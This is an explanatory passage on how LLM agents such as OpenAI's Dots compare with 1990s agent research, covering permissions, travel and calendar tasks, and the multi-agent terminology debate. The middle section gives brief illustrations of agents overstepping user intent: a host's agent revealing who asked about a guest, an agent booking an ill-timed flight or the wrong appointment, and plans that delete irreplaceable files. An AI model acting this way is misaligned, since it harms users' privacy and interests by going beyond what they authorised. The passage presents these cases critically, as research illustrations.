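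Voorhees (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Dots* that a Dot can at first use only its own computer, and that it asks for permission when a task requires something else, such as the user's calendar or desktop computer. He found these requests well paced and gradually let his Dot do more, which is how Maes and Kozierok had expected trust to develop. He was less happy that he could have only one Dot and could not search his long conversation with it.

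A Dot can also connect to only one Mac at a time, and Voorhees uses several. He wanted each Dot to join its owner's private network as a separate device, as Meta's rival agent, Muse, already can. Maes predicted in 1995 that ordinary people would have software assistants. Some thirty years later, with Dots available for $20 a month, that was starting to come true.

Nwana and Ndumu's hardest request was for a report on six competitors' financial results, with at most £400 to spend on access fees. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) listed "analyze three competitors and create a slide deck" among the requests its product could handle. The company has since marked that page as outdated. Researching six companies instead of three takes longer but requires no new ability.

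OpenAI's example requests also included buying the ingredients for a Japanese breakfast, so it already expected its agent to handle purchases. Keeping to the budget may be harder. *Agentifying Agentic AI* (Dignum and Dignum, 2025) warned that such systems often handle combinations of numerical limits badly. That warning was based on earlier models, and the user does not have to rely on the model to control spending anyway. A payment account with a £400 limit would stop the agent from overspending, just as Telescript's permits did. Someone would still have to check the report's figures for accuracy.

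Another request was to filter out messages from Bob, summarise them, and present the summary when the user had a free quarter of an hour. Sorting and summarising text are among the things language models do best. Finding the right moment also requires access to a calendar. Seo (2026), a reporter who tried Dots for four days for the Korean news site iNews24, asked her Dot when she could fit in a lunch the following week. It listed the free slots and offered to check where her other appointments were, so it could allow for travel. It also pointed out that registration for an event in her calendar closed that day. Her Dot thus showed all the abilities that the request about Bob requires, though she did not test them on her mail.

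Seo then asked for help with a weekend in Gangneung, a city on the Korean coast. The program compared trains and places to stay, picked lodgings she could reach by bus from the station, and found the booking page. OpenAI says Dots can make travel arrangements, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. Seo's example ends before the payment, and a weekend trip within Korea is easier to arrange than a journey from a town outside London to the American East Coast. Still, the program did most of what a secretary would have done by telephone in 1999.

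Some smaller requests on the list now look easy, such as finding the date of a lunch with John in February. But the reports on Dots come from OpenAI or from people who had used the program for a few days. They show what the program can do but not how often it makes mistakes. Nwana and Ndumu complained in 1999 about the same lack of user studies.

### What happened to the six obstacles

Nwana and Ndumu expected a travel program to negotiate with programs that represented airlines and hotels. A Dot instead reads the websites that railways and hotels have made for human customers, which avoids much of the problem of getting programs to understand each other.

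| Obstacle in 1999 | What language models changed | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Finding services | An agent can search the Web as a person would, without a special directory | Judging which sources to trust |
| A common message format | Agents can exchange ordinary sentences | Ambiguous messages, and the cost of producing them |
| A shared ontology | A model can infer from context what "first leg" means | Two companies may still use "fare" differently |
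| Old databases | An agent can use pages and screens designed for people | Owners can refuse access |
| Planning | Plans no longer depend on a logical description of every service | No guarantee that a plan will work |
| Monitoring the trip | A model can read news about a strike | Changing the right bookings without supervision |

The change is greatest for ontologies and old databases. ShopBot and the Internet Softbot both relied on people to describe products or services in advance. A language model has learned from a huge amount of text what people usually mean by words such as "fare" and "departure", and it can apply this to a page it has never seen, so a railway does not have to rewrite its database or agree on a shared vocabulary.

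This works less well when there is an agent at both ends. Dignum and Dignum give the example of someone who wants to avoid a guest and asks a personal agent to find out when the guest will arrive. The personal agent then asks the host's agent, which should answer only if it already has the time on record. But the host's agent might try to help by asking the guest, and explain who wants to know. The older agent languages could use different message types to ask what an agent already knew and to ask it to find out, whereas in ordinary language the sender has to remember to spell out the difference.

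Language models have also brought a disadvantage in planning, the one problem that Nwana and Ndumu thought researchers were handling well. Dignum and Dignum describe an agent that books sensible flights to a conference one year, but the next time books a return flight on the last morning because it is on sale. Another agent can't get an appointment with the right person, so it makes one with somebody else who is free. They argue that a wrong action can be worse than none, because other agents may act on it before anyone notices. They prefer a traditional agent that keeps track of the goal and checks the results, with a language model handling the details.

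These examples are illustrations, not measured failures, and newer models may make such mistakes less often. The older methods also guaranteed less than the comparison suggests. For example, the Internet Softbot's guaranteed plans could still delete irreplaceable files. A language model is more likely to infer that the user wants to keep those files, but that isn't guaranteed either.

### Are LLM agents reinventing earlier work?

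Several veterans of the first wave of agent research think "agentic AI" is a new name for an old idea. Botti (2025), in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, argues that it refers to what researchers have long called intelligent agents. He traces "agentic" to psychology, where Albert Bandura used it in 1986 for people's capacity to act intentionally and control their lives. Critics in the 1990s complained that vendors relabelled old programs as "agents". Botti instead complains that companies have renamed an old idea and so lost sight of the research on it. He admits that many people in industry use the established terms correctly.

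*Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* (La Malfa et al., 2025) argues that many systems described as groups of LLM agents lack features that the older field considered essential. For instance, independent agents work at their own pace, so one may receive new data before it has finished with the last batch, a problem programmers have studied for decades. La Malfa and colleagues found only 22 papers, among more than 1,400, that dealt explicitly with such timing. In most systems the models took turns or worked in parallel on separate pieces of work.

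La Malfa and colleagues also argue that some "multi-agent" systems amount to a majority vote among several copies of a model. Voting may improve the answer, but the copies do not negotiate or pursue goals of their own. The neglect of coordination is a practical problem as well as one of terminology. They cite a survey in which misunderstandings and poor coordination between agents accounted for 37% of the failures.

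Dignum and Dignum compared ten ideas from the older research with current practice. They judged that six, including negotiation, reputation and voting, were absent, rarely used or not explicit, and that the other four were present only in a crude form. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) adds that an LLM's dependence on prompts makes it harder to claim that the LLM is autonomous, although its command of language gives it a powerful way to interact with others.

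La Malfa and colleagues describe objections to their position. Companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI favour simple designs in which a central program or model assigns work and collects the results. Supporters think this is enough for complex tasks, and expect better memory and fewer errors to solve many of the remaining problems. They also think that agents that follow a coordinator do not need special training in how to cooperate or compete.

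This is a good reply for systems with a single owner. Five copies of a model that work for the same company have no conflicting interests, so they need neither negotiation nor a reputation system. Nwana and Ndumu had made much the same point about problems with one owner. Some of the ideas that Dignum and Dignum found missing may be absent because nobody needs them yet.

The reply is weaker where agents belong to different people. If a traveller's agent bargains with a hotel's, neither side will accept a coordinator that works for the other, and each has a reason to mislead. Researchers studied this situation in the older work on negotiation, and under some of their methods a more powerful computer provably brings no advantage. Companies have started to publish formats for messages between agents, such as Google's A2A, and La Malfa and colleagues want the designers of these formats to draw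 on the earlier research.

The complaints come from people whose own work is at stake. Wooldridge co-wrote both the Fetch.ai report and the paper by La Malfa and colleagues, and Luck co-wrote the paper. They are well placed to recognise an old idea, but they have not shown that systems based on the older methods would do better today. Nwana and Ndumu had made the same complaint about the agent researchers of the 1990s. Dignum and Dignum accept part of the blame, writing that their community "failed to communicate and leverage" its own work.

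AWS, Amazon's cloud computing division, devotes a page of a customer guide to a work from the first wave, Nwana's 1996 survey. The page, *Nwana's typology and the rise of software agents*, lists six key attributes as the basis of his classification, but Nwana used three: autonomy, learning and cooperation. Four of the six listed make up Wooldridge and Jennings's weak notion of agency.
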